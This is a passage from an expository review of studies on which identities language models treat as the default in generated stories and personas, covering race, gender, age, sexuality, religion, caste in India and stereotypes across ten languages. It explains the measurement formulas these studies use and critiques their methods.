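The last prompt asked for a sketch of Riley, a bullied teenager, without giving Riley's gender. Of the 197 responses, 90 called Riley "they", 43 used "he", 12 used "she", and 52 avoided pronouns almost completely. Nearly every "he" and "she" came from Bard. ChatGPT and the balanced mode of Bing leaned toward "they", while the creative mode of Bing mostly repeated the name, even writing "Rileyself" twice. Gillespie concluded that developers had almost certainly intervened to keep the tools from assigning a gender. The intervention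 apparently changed little besides the pronouns, since none of the stories had Riley bullied over gender identity, race, class or disability.

A developer could reply that users who want a queer love story can ask for one. Gillespie agrees that this works, since he got two men falling in love every time he asked for them. But he argues that visibility also matters for people who would never ask, because seeing a group in ordinary stories helps establish that its members belong in ordinary life. He adds that users tend to stick with defaults, and that someone who receives one straight story can't tell how rarely queer ones come up. The argument is plausible, but it concerns effects on readers, and his audit examined only what the tools produced.

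### Half a million stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test a few months later, reported in *Laissez-Faire Harms*. Between August 16 and November 7, 2023, they collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 at default settings. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these results also describe older models.

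The researchers wrote 50 scenarios: 15 about school subjects ("Learning"), 15 about occupations ("Labor") and 20 about partners, friends and siblings ("Love"). Each scenario had a power-neutral prompt and a power-laden prompt. The first might ask for an American student who excels in science class, and the second for an American star student who helps a struggling classmate. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times. None of the prompts mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation.

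Shieh and colleagues used two ratios to summarize the results. The representation ratio applies to the power-neutral stories:

representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the comparator

Their comparator was mostly the US census, a choice that raises problems of its own. A group with 10% of the characters and 20% of the population would have a ratio of 0.5. The subordination ratio applies to the power-laden stories:

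subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters ÷ group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often as the struggling student, the patient or the friend who borrows money than as the star student, the doctor or the lender. Calculating it doesn't require census data, because it compares the model's stories only with one another. A group that rarely appears in either kind of role can still have a ratio of 1.

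For gender, a program looked for pronouns, titles and words such as "husband". Race was harder, since the stories rarely state it, and 91% of them used only first names. The researchers therefore assigned each name a set of probabilities:

likelihood of a race, given a name = people with that name who identify as that race ÷ all people with that name

Most of the figures came from Florida's voter rolls, which list the self-reported race of 27.4 million people. Of the voters named John, 88.0% are white. A story about John therefore adds 0.88 to the count of white characters and a combined 0.12 to the counts of the other groups. The share of white characters is the average of the white fractions across all the stories. Since the rolls have no category for Middle Eastern or North African people, or a separate one for Pacific Islanders, the researchers estimated the figures for these groups from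 the names and countries of people on Wikipedia.

By this method, white characters made up between 71.0% (ChatGPT 3.5, Learning) and 84.1% (PaLM 2, Love) of the power-neutral stories. No other group exceeded 13.2%. The median representation ratio for white characters was about 1.25 in Learning and 1.34 in Labor. The medians for racial minorities ranged from 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African names, to 0.66, for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander names.

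Women were slightly overrepresented compared with men, with a ratio of 1.07, so these models did not show the male default Lorde described. Characters with non-binary pronouns appeared at about a tenth of their census share. Fewer than 3% of the romantic couples were anything other than a man and a woman, and the ratios ranged from 0.28 for two women to 0.04 for two non-binary people.

Adding a second, weaker character brought more minorities into the stories, mostly in the weaker role. The counts for single names in the Learning stories make this easiest to see:

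| Name | Likeliest group | Student who excels alone | Star student who helps | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Latino | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Latino | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

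Amari is an exception that comes from one model, PaLM 2, which repeatedly used the name for star students. The table also shows a narrow range of names, with Sarah and John accounting for nearly a quarter of the 75,000 power-neutral Learning stories. A high-probability name can become this common when the software keeps drawing from the same probabilities.

The effect of gender depended on the setting. White women tended to be dominant in Learning (a median subordination ratio of 0.25), and white men in Labor (0.69). Asian women were dominant in Learning (0.45) but subordinate in Labor (3.75), while Asian men were heavily subordinate in Learning (7.70) and close to even in Labor. In stories about straight couples with unequal finances, the man had the stronger position 66% of the time.

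The most quoted results are far larger, with some groups "thousands of times" more likely to appear in the weaker role. They come from another measure, which counts only names whose likelihood of belonging to one race is above a threshold, repeats the calculation for every threshold from 1% to 100%, and takes the median. For Latino boys and men in Claude 2.0's Learning stories, the median was 1,308.6. The raw counts explain why it is so large. In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. A second star student named Juan would have halved that ratio, so the exact size of such numbers means little. The direction is much more secure, because minority characters were more often subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations of race, gender, model and setting, and white characters in one of 30.

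The researchers also read samples of the stories, in which many of the weaker characters were foreigners. Maria, for example, had just moved from Mexico and was struggling in Spanish class, although Spanish was her first language. Of 13 stories with an Inuit character, 12 were about a sick patient. In one Labor story, a social worker named Elizabeth helps a teenager whose parents have thrown her out for being gay. The researchers cite this as an example of marking because the story states the girl's sexuality but not Elizabeth's. The plot needs that detail, so one story does not prove a habit. But the words "gay" and "transgender" were rare, and ten of their twelve uses in the Labor stories described subordinate characters.

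### What first names can show

A fictional character has no race beyond what the text suggests, so the character's name cannot mislead readers about race as a real person's name can. The name is a clue that readers may or may not take up. Shieh and colleagues say they measure "observed identity" for this reason, and they cite studies in which employers treated applicants differently based on their names. Still, several features of the method affect the numbers.

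Florida's voters are 63.87% white, compared with 59.30% of the US population in the 2021 census figures the researchers used. A model that picked names exactly as often as they occur among those voters would have a representation ratio of about 1.08 for white characters without favoring any group. That accounts for part of the 1.25 to 1.34 the researchers found and leaves an excess of roughly 16% to 24%. Florida also has many older residents and a large Cuban population, so its mix of names is unusual in ways that are harder to correct for.

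Counting in fractions can hide a default or exaggerate one. If every character in every story were called John, the method would count 12% of them as not white, even though nothing in any story suggested that. If an author writes about a Black man called John and makes his race clear in other ways, the method still counts him mostly as white.

The problem is worst for small groups. The models produced almost no names with a likelihood above 24% of being Pacific Islander, or above 10% of being Native American. The ratio of 0.66 for Pacific Islanders is therefore a sum of small likelihoods from names that mostly belong to other people, and a reader might go through thousands of stories without recognizing a Pacific Islander character. But the missing names do not prove that the models left these groups out, because many Native Americans have first names that are common among everyone else,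 and a count of first names could not identify them.

Names and pronouns also don't reliably indicate whether someone is transgender or bisexual, and the study did not measure religion, class or disability. Of the traits on Lorde's list, it covers race, gender and part of sexuality.

The prompts also have limits. They all contained the word "American", which the researchers chose as a term for anyone living in the United States, but which may have made some names more likely to appear. A student who "excels" is hardly neutral, so the power-neutral Learning stories measure who appears as a successful student rather than who appears as a student in general.

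These weaknesses mostly affect the representation ratios. They affect the subordination ratios less, because the same name list, with the same errors, applies to both roles. For example, the use of Florida's voter rolls cannot explain why Maria appears as a struggling student 37 times as often as she appears as a star student.

### Later versions and a partial rerun

Shieh and colleagues later expanded the paper into *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, which uses the same stories and has nearly identical figures. A journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The study can no longer be repeated exactly because many of the original models are offline.

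In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (2026), Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues came closest to rerunning the original study. They first searched its 500,000 stories for characters whom the text linked to another country. They found 210 in the 250,000 power-neutral stories, although about one in seven US residents was born abroad. The count misses immigrants whose origin the story doesn't mention. In the power-laden stories, 8,919 such references were to the subordinate character and 145 to the dominant one. Italians made up 42% of the dominant group, and nearly all of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food.

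Nguyen and colleagues then sent the 50 power-laden prompts to a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, with a different country in each version. Of the 1,500 stories about someone "from the United States", 21 (1.4%) had a subordinate character from another country. They compare this with 1.8% for the older models and conclude that the change of model made little difference. But the 1.8% comes from dividing 8,919 by all 500,000 stories, half of which came from prompts with no subordinate role. Dividing by only the 250,000 stories from prompts with that role gives 3.6%, so the newer model produced such characters less than half as often.

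The fall may have causes other than progress. The wording had changed from "American" to "from the United States", and the 3.6% is an average over five models that may have differed widely. The direction stayed the same. In all 172 new stories that gave a character a second country, that character had the subordinate role, whichever nation the prompt named. The rerun covers only nationality, so it cannot show whether Sarah and Maria have changed places. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) have since collected more than 650,000 open-ended stories from 23 newer models in ten languages, but their different design makes direct comparison with the 2023 figures difficult.

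## Which of Lorde's attributes do recent models treat as the default?

The stories that Gillespie and Shieh and colleagues collected came from 2023 models and cover only part of Lorde's list. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer models and add age and religion. Their results match roughly half of the list. When a prompt doesn't specify these attributes, models still tend to write about people who are young, heterosexual and apparently financially comfortable. They no longer tend to write about men, at least in stories about jobs. The results for race and religion depend on the model and the prompt.

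| Attribute | What recent models produce by default | Does Lorde's attribute hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Young | People of about 30 | Yes |
| Male | Women in most stories about jobs, males in stories about animals | Reversed for people at work, holds for animals |
| White | Mostly white people, unless the prompt names a job | Partly |
| Heterosexual | Heterosexual people, with one model as a partial exception | Yes |
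| Christian | Agnostics in three models, Christians in two | Partly |
| Financially secure | Professionals in large cities | Probably, on indirect evidence |
| Thin | Unknown | Unknown |

### Age

The clearest recent evidence concerns age. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked for 500-word stories "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" and "for a person" on each of 22 everyday topics, such as online banking, making friends and debt repayment. Each model answered each of the 66 prompts three times. The 198 stories "for a person" are neutral because their prompts don't specify an age.

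The researchers first measured which of the other two groups the neutral stories resembled. They used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors, written cos, is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Each neutral story then received a "default-age lean":

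lean = cos(neutral story, average young-adult story) − cos(neutral story, average older-adult story)

Both averages come from the same model's stories on the same topic, so the formula compares a story about online banking only with other stories about online banking. If a neutral story had a similarity of 0.90 to the young-adult average and 0.86 to the older-adult average (invented figures), its lean would be +0.04. A positive lean means the story reads more like one about a young adult than an older adult.

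The average lean was +0.043 toward younger adults, and only current politics, one of the 22 topics, leaned toward older adults. The lean toward younger adults was strongest for social media, career growth and personal finances, and close to zero for online banking and rising prices. All three models leaned young on average, Llama the most (+0.060) and Gemini the least (+0.029). The consistent direction is better evidence than the size of these numbers, which means little by itself because stories by one model on the same topic resemble each other.

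A lean doesn't measure the characters' actual ages, so Sojib and colleagues also had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read every story and record the main character's age. When a story gave no age, Claude estimated one from clues such as career stage or retirement. The median age was 23 in the young-adult stories, 72 in the older-adult stories and 30 in the neutral ones. The middle half of the neutral characters were between 27 and 34.

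So about half of the neutral characters were 30 or younger, and about three-quarters were 34 or younger. Only 29% of American adults are under 35. Middle age almost disappeared: 6% of the neutral characters were aged 40 to 59, compared with about three in ten American adults. Another 15 characters were 60 or over, and all of them came from Gemini. (Gemini also named 64 of its 66 older-adult characters Arthur.)

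Only 24% of the neutral stories stated the character's age. The median age in those stories was also 30, which suggests that Claude's estimates for the rest were reasonable. So in most stories the character is young, but the text doesn't give an age. Youth seems fairly close to an unmarked identity here, as well as being the frequency default.

The choice of topics explains some of this. The median age was 26 in stories about employment, career growth and future savings, apparently because models set these stories at the start of a career, and 38 in stories about new technology. But people in their forties and fifties also have jobs, savings and bank accounts, so the topics can't explain their near absence. The wording is a smaller worry because, although "a story for an older adult" could describe the reader instead of the character, the ages show that the models nearly always applied it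 to the character.

When the prompt asked for an older adult, the stories were often about loss or needing help. A younger character helped the older one in about 55% of these stories. In one Gemini story, a refrigerator locks its owner's protein drawer to protect him. Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories and younger characters in 57% of theirs, a difference that could be due to chance. The sentence about Margaret that gave the paper its title comes from a Llama story about career growth. It compliments her, but it only makes sense if readers expect a woman her age not to want a change.

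### Gender

Lorde's norm is male, but Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a female default in ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B. For each of 106 occupations, they asked each model 75 times for the opening of a story whose main character had that occupation and a full name. They inferred the character's gender from the first name.

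Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of a model's characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. Lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women, although people tend to picture them as slightly more male. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) later found that between 77% and 100% of the American chief executives that six models invented were women.

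Chen and colleagues suspect that tuning with human feedback caused the reversal. To check, they ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before such tuning became common, and 82% of its characters were men. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and learned from older text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

The models changed the number of women much more than the order of the jobs. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male in each model's stories. They compared this ranking with US labor statistics and with a 2003 survey in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, considers every possible pair of jobs:

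tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

All ten models matched the survey better than they matched the labor statistics, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more than facts. But the gap is small. For Llama 3.2 3B, tau was 0.70 with the survey and 0.64 with the statistics. Ignoring ties, about 85% of pairs of jobs were in the same order as in the survey and 82% as in the statistics. For GPT-4o, the figures are 78% and 77%. A safer conclusion is that the models kept the usual ranking of jobs, from those people think of as women's to those they think of as men's, and added women to nearly all of them.

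A model can also have a different default for each job. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, collected over 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Each profile had to state a gender and an ethnicity. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. Across the four models, the majority gender in the profiles usually matched that of the real workforce, but it was wrong in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and 20 of those 27 had a majority of women. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of American chefs. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce. Truck drivers, electricians and construction workers were even more heavily male in the profiles than in real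 life.

The same model can also default to different genders in different tasks. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated test-takers' yes-or-no answers to a 24-question personality test about traits such as shyness and worry. They asked each model to describe the person behind each set of answers. The model had to supply the person's age, gender, race, religion, sexual orientation, occupation, location and political outlook. Each model invented 826 people in each of ten rounds. All five models date from 2024.

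| | White | Male | Heterosexual | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6% | 9.0% | 99.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 44.8% | 70.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0% | 8.9% | 96.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.1% | 77.9% | 99.98% | 61.2% |
| US adults, for comparison | 60% | 49% | 86% | 61% |

Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote mostly about women in Chen and colleagues' stories, made all of these people men. GPT-3.5 and Claude made about nine in ten of them women. GPT-4o had the widest mix, with 45% men, 26% women and 29% non-binary people. The average age was between 28 and 32 for every model, which agrees with the story study.

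The male default also appeared when the characters were animals. Finkley and colleagues gave six models the middle of a story, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river'", using seven animals and four places, and asked for up to three more sentences. Across the 23,800 stories, 40.6% of the animals were masculine, 2.2% were feminine, and the rest had no gender. When a model assigned a gender, it chose masculine 95% of the time. Of 3,400 bears, eight were female. GPT-5.1 had the highest masculine share (65.2%), compared with 40.2% for the older GPT-4o, and OLMo3 had the lowest (11.5%).

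Both studies tested GPT-4o, which wrote mostly women in the stories about jobs but 14 masculine animals for every feminine one, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers corrected the well-known bias in stories about doctors and flight attendants but didn't consider stories about talking animals, though they didn't test this. The difference in prompts could also matter, because a lawyer with a full name usually needs a gendered first name, while a bear can remain "the bear".

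People also make the animal masculine more often than feminine. In an earlier survey, 1,327 readers of the online magazine The Pudding continued almost the same story, and 39.8% made the animal masculine and 13.4% feminine. Finkley and colleagues conclude that models are six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal. But the readers saw only the version set at a river, and in the models' river stories 2.8% of the animals were feminine, which makes the difference about fivefold. The models also made fewer animals masculine in these stories (31.6%) than the readers did.

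### Race

The persona study strongly supports a white default. In four of the five models, at least 88% of the invented people were white. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with 62% white and 35% Asian. Image generators show the same pattern. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with prompts that didn't mention race, and a classifier labeled 96.4% of 3,200 people in the images as white. An image generator has to give a person some skin tone, whereas a story can leave it out.

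A model can also have a default point of view. Researchers and companies increasingly use models instead of people to label text, and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models' labels with those of different groups of people. When the models were not told to answer as anyone in particular, their labels matched those of white and college-educated annotators most closely, and matched men's and women's equally well. This is evidence about whose judgments a model reproduces, and the characters it writes may not follow the same pattern.

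In the occupational profiles, by contrast, van der Linden and colleagues found that white workers were underrepresented relative to the real workforce by an average of 31 percentage points, and Black workers by 9. Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

Part of the white shortfall comes from how people are counted. The official statistics count a white Hispanic worker in both groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The models could also assign two labels but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. If the statistics and the models had both used one label per person, the four differences would add up to roughly zero, but they add up to −11 points (−31 − 9 + 17 + 12). If most workers with two labels are white and Hispanic, counting them only as Hispanic makes the white shortfall closer to 20 points than to 31.

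That is still a large shortfall, and it comes from stereotypes about particular jobs. Mistral's biologists were Asian 87 percentage points more often than biologists in the real workforce, and DeepSeek's librarians 82 points more often. Gemini came close to the real variety of races within most jobs, yet 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Naming a job seems to replace a general white default with the race the model associates with that job.

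The two sets of results disagree about whether white people dominate, but the models underrepresented Black people in both. In the persona study, Black people made up less than 1% of each model's invented population, and three of the models produced none. In the occupational profiles, all four models gave Black workers less than their real share, and most of those who appeared were in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver.

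### Sexuality

Four of the five models in the persona study made at least 96% of their personas heterosexual. Among GPT-4o's personas, 30% were LGBTQ+, over three times the 9% that Gallup found among American adults.

In Claude's population, 3.22% of people were non-binary and 3.22% were LGBTQ+. Both shares were 0.14% in GPT-3.5's population, and they were 29.2% and 29.9% in GPT-4o's. The simplest explanation for such similar shares is that almost every LGBTQ+ person was also non-binary. If so, gay men, lesbians, and bisexual men and women were nearly absent even from GPT-4o's population, which seemed the most inclusive. The paper doesn't report how the two categories overlap, so this is an inference.

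Amidei and colleagues then changed the test answers to give the highest score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behavior. The LGBTQ+ share rose from 3% to 99% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 30% to 94% in GPT-4o. The other three models changed little or not at all. The researchers know of no study that links the trait to being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as a sign of disorder. In Claude, heterosexuality was the default only for people with ordinary personalities.

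Lorde's list doesn't mention being cisgender (identifying with the sex recorded at one's birth), but it may belong there. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* measured the probability that 16 models gave to endings such as "a man", "a woman" or "nonbinary" after phrases like "The person who has testosterone is". Most of the models tied "man" and "woman" closely to sex characteristics, and larger models did so more strongly. In some models, random nouns unrelated to people fit these phrases better than "transgender" or "nonbinary" did. These results only cover associations between words, and a finished product can describe people quite differently, as GPT-4o's many non-binary personas show.

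### Religion

In the persona study, only the two Llama models had a Christian default. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude made between 85% and 99.9% of their personas agnostic. None of the five models generated a Muslim or Jewish persona. So in three of the models, having no religion has replaced Christianity as the default, but members of minority religions are still missing.

This result depends on a prompt that required a stated religious position for every person. A story can leave religion out or imply it through a holiday or a funeral. In Gillespie's stories from 2023, every named holiday was either Christian or secular American, and an agnostic character could celebrate all of them. Models that seldom describe anyone as a believer may therefore still treat Christian customs as the unstated norm. A brief search found no newer count of religion in stories set in the United States.

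### Money and body size

Nobody seems to have directly measured how financially secure a model's default person is, but the jobs in the persona study suggest a comfortable life. Most of the invented people worked in fields such as finance, technology, design, research or health care, and most lived in large American cities such as New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Los Angeles. This fits the white-collar couples in Gillespie's love stories. But occupation is only a rough guide to financial security, since a designer in San Francisco may have debts and no savings.

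The occupational profiles did include salaries, but the prompt specified the job, so these figures show the pay the models associate with each job, not the income they give a person by default. The models ranked the jobs by pay fairly accurately but overstated salaries for prestigious jobs such as chief executive. They also mostly failed to reproduce the pay gap between men and women. In the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, the median gap was $7,592 a year in men's favor among real workers and zero in three of the four models.

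As for thinness, none of these studies recorded anyone's body size. A brief search found no study of generated text that did, but one may exist. Size would be harder to study than race or gender because names and pronouns give no clue to it. Counting words such as "slim" and "heavyset" would show which sizes a model mentions, but not which size readers are supposed to picture when the text mentions none.

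### India

Lorde described an American norm, leaving open that other places could have different ones. In GPT-4 Turbo's stories set in India, the default is a heterosexual Hindu from one of the higher castes. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) found this in 7,200 stories the model wrote about births, weddings and deaths in the Indian states of Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh.

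Caste is a hereditary ranking that began in Hinduism and still affects whom many Indians marry. India's government recognizes three broad disadvantaged groups (Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes), which together make up about 64% of the population. Everyone else belongs to the General castes. Half of the prompts asked GPT-4 Turbo to mention the main characters' caste where relevant, and the researchers matched the castes in those stories to the official groups.

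With the plain version of the prompt, General castes were overrepresented relative to their share of the population in every state. The excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh in stories about births, and from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh in stories about deaths. Hindus were also overrepresented in every state and in all three kinds of story, although they are already the large majority. Every couple in the wedding stories was a man and a woman.

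To test whether a light nudge would help, Seth and colleagues showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. This often reduced the excess of General castes, sometimes to below their real share in Rajasthan and Odisha, but they generally stayed above it in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. The nudges made little difference to religion except in Odisha, where the model began to write about "tribal" rituals, usually without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the most invented castes, at 18% of the caste names.

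The researchers suggest, based on this, that GPT-4 Turbo has a "winner-take-all" tendency: a group with a small advantage in the training text dominates the output almost completely. They argue that Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population, must appear far more often in the training text than in these stories. That is likely, but OpenAI hasn't published the training text, so nobody outside the company can check how large the exaggeration is.

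One result went against their expectations. Marriages between caste groups were much more common in the stories than in real life, where many families still disapprove of them. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model picked the caste of each partner separately. If p is a group's share of the population, then random pairing gives:

share of mixed marriages = sum of p × (1 − p) over all groups

With three groups of 50%, 30% and 20% (invented figures), 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16, or 62%, of marriages would be mixed. The rates in the stories were close to the formula's results for each state. If the suspicion is right, caste in the model's stories was a label that had no effect on whom anyone married.

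### South Africa

White people make up about 7% of South Africa's population, but a small study suggests that chatbots may still treat them as the unmarked group there. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings between September 2025 and February 2026, one about a character getting out of bed and the other about a character collecting a school-leaving certificate. They used twelve names that suggest different South African communities, which produced 96 stories.

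Characters with Black African names usually lived in or near a township, an area where the apartheid government forced Black people to live. They worried about money and had opportunities because their families had made sacrifices. Characters with Afrikaans names, such as Schalk, had university places and career plans. The name "Jo-Anne Mitchell" sounds English and might belong to people of several races, and it led to a warm family celebration without hardship. McKenna and Tshuma conclude that the chatbots treat such a name as racially unmarked and therefore as white.

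The conclusion is reasonable but partly circular. The stories don't state Jo-Anne's race, and the main sign that she is white is that her story resembles those of characters with white-sounding names. Each chatbot completed each opening only once per name, and the two authors interpreted the stories themselves. Some of their sharpest contrasts, such as the one between Schalk and Nompilo, compare a white man with a Black woman, so they don't separate the effects of race from those of gender.

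One example concerns nationality, which isn't on Lorde's list. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the name "Sioux McKenna" without any context, it put her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna used her own account, the character became a South African academic who drank rooibos tea. This single pair of stories only hints that an English-sounding name may bring back an American default as well as a white one, while a name like Schalk or Nompilo keeps the story in southern Africa.

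### Ten languages

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stereotypes often change with the language to fit the places where people speak it, which suggests that models don't carry American assumptions everywhere. The prompts combined 79 identities with 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, which gave 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages. Each prompt gave one trait of the main character, for example that she was Jewish or that he lived in the countryside. Other models then read the stories and recorded the character's remaining traits.

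The researchers looked for traits that appeared unusually often with a named identity, using a ratio called lift:

lift = share of characters with the trait among those with the named identity ÷ share with the trait among all characters

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of the Jewish characters did (invented figures), the lift would be 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically reliable associations with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in the United Kingdom judged which of these reinforced harmful stereotypes. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters to finance. The results show which groups a model stereotypes in each language, but because every prompt named an identity, they can't show whom a model writes about in Hindi or Arabic when the prompt names none.

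About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations. Spanish and Portuguese did too, to a lesser degree, and stories in those two languages were most often set in Latin America. Other associations, such as the one between poverty and disability, appeared in all ten.

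For each language, Le Jeune and colleagues also listed which groups are unmarked and which are protected minorities where it is spoken. Where the tests gave a clear result, models generally produced fewer harmful associations about the unmarked groups and more about the minorities. So the local majority tends to be favored, as Lorde's norm is in America. The British raters, 90% of whom were white, may have missed some insults that are obvious in India or Brazil, so the real differences between languages could be larger. None of the ten languages is from sub-Saharan Africa.

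Christians were the main exception. Models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages whose speakers mostly treat Christianity as normal, and fewer in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues think the word "Christian" suggests a different kind of person in each language. In English stories, a character labeled "Christian" often resembled a working-class Latin American immigrant and was given the stereotypes about that group. Markedness offers a related explanation. Where most people are Christian, writers seldom mention it, and the characters they do call Christian are likely to be unusual in some other way. A prompt that asks for a Christian character may therefore produce one who differs from the default in other ways.

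## How does the text change when an identity is named?

Labels other than "Christian" also change more about a character than they state. A named-identity prompt, such as a request to describe a Black man, specifies one or two facts and leaves the rest open. Researchers send the same prompt with different identities and look for differences in everything the prompt didn't specify.

### The Marked Personas method

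Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky developed a widely used method for this comparison in *Marked Personas*. A model first writes many personas, or short descriptions of an imagined person, from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." A program then finds the words that are unusually common in the personas of a marked group compared with those of an unmarked group. The researchers treated white people as the unmarked group for race and men as the unmarked group for gender. Nobody has to list the stereotypes in advance, so the method can find ones the researchers didn't expect.

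Comparing raw frequencies would give misleading results. A word that appears three times in one set and never in the other looks like a perfect marker, but three uses could easily be luck. The researchers therefore used weighted log-odds, a formula that the political scientist Burt Monroe and colleagues published in 2008. It needs six counts for each word:

- a is the number of times the word occurs in the marked group's personas, and A is the total number of words in those personas.
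- b and B are the same counts for the unmarked group.
- p and P are the same counts for the other texts in the dataset. They serve as the prior, an estimate of how common the word is in general.

The formula adds the prior to both groups, calculates the odds of the word in each, and takes the difference between the logarithms:

δ = ln[(a + p) ÷ (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) ÷ (B + P − b − p)]

A positive δ means that the word is more typical of the marked group. The variance of δ shows how uncertain it is, and the z-score compares δ with that uncertainty:

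variance ≈ 1 ÷ (a + p) + 1 ÷ (b + p)

z = δ ÷ √variance

Suppose "resilience" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about Black people, 4 times in 10,000 words about white people, and 20 times in 20,000 words of other texts (invented figures). With the prior added, the counts are 50 and 24, each out of 30,000 words:

- δ = ln(50 ÷ 29,950) − ln(24 ÷ 29,976) ≈ 0.73
- variance ≈ 1/50 + 1/24 ≈ 0.062
- z ≈ 0.73 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 3.0

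The method keeps words with a z-score above 1.96, so "resilience" passes. The prior makes the test conservative. The word is 7.5 times as frequent in the Black personas, but the formula treats its odds as only about twice as high. A word with three uses in the Black personas, none in the white ones and one in the other texts would have a larger δ (1.39), but its variance of 1.25 would give a z-score of only 1.24, so the method would discard it.

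For a combined group such as Black women, a word must pass two tests, one against the white personas and one against the male personas. Because the program tests so many words, a few may pass by chance, so the words with the highest scores are the most reliable.

### Words for marked groups

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 in December 2022 and GPT-4 in May 2023, so the results describe models that are now several generations old. They combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders, and each model wrote 90 personas for each of the 15 combinations, or 2,700 in total. These are some of the words that distinguished each group:

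| Group | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles |
| Black | strength, community, powerful, resilience, crown |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, smooth, heritage, delicate |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, culture, beard |
| Latino | vibrant, heritage, passionate, dancing, proud |
| Men | beard, jawline, muscular, sports, jeans |
| Women | delicate, petite, beauty, grace, curves |
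| Non-binary people | gender, identity, norms, expectations, pronouns |

The generated descriptions of white people mentioned hair and eye color, while those of other racial groups also mentioned culture, traditions and inner strength. Non-binary personas mostly talked about being non-binary. Some words imply a comparison. "Petite", for example, means small relative to a usual size, and *Marked Personas* argues that the usual size here is a white person's.

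The same patterns appeared in a smaller set of stories. Apart from explicit labels, the only words that distinguished the unmarked groups' stories were "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and phrases such as "worked hard" were typical of stories about marked groups, especially women of color.

As a check, the researchers removed the explicit identity words and trained a classifier to recognize each group's personas. It was 96% accurate for GPT-4 and 92% accurate for GPT-3.5. A classifier that always answered "no" for one of 15 equally large groups would be right 93% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. The better support is that the classifier relied on many of the same words as the log-odds method.

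### Human writers and positive stereotypes

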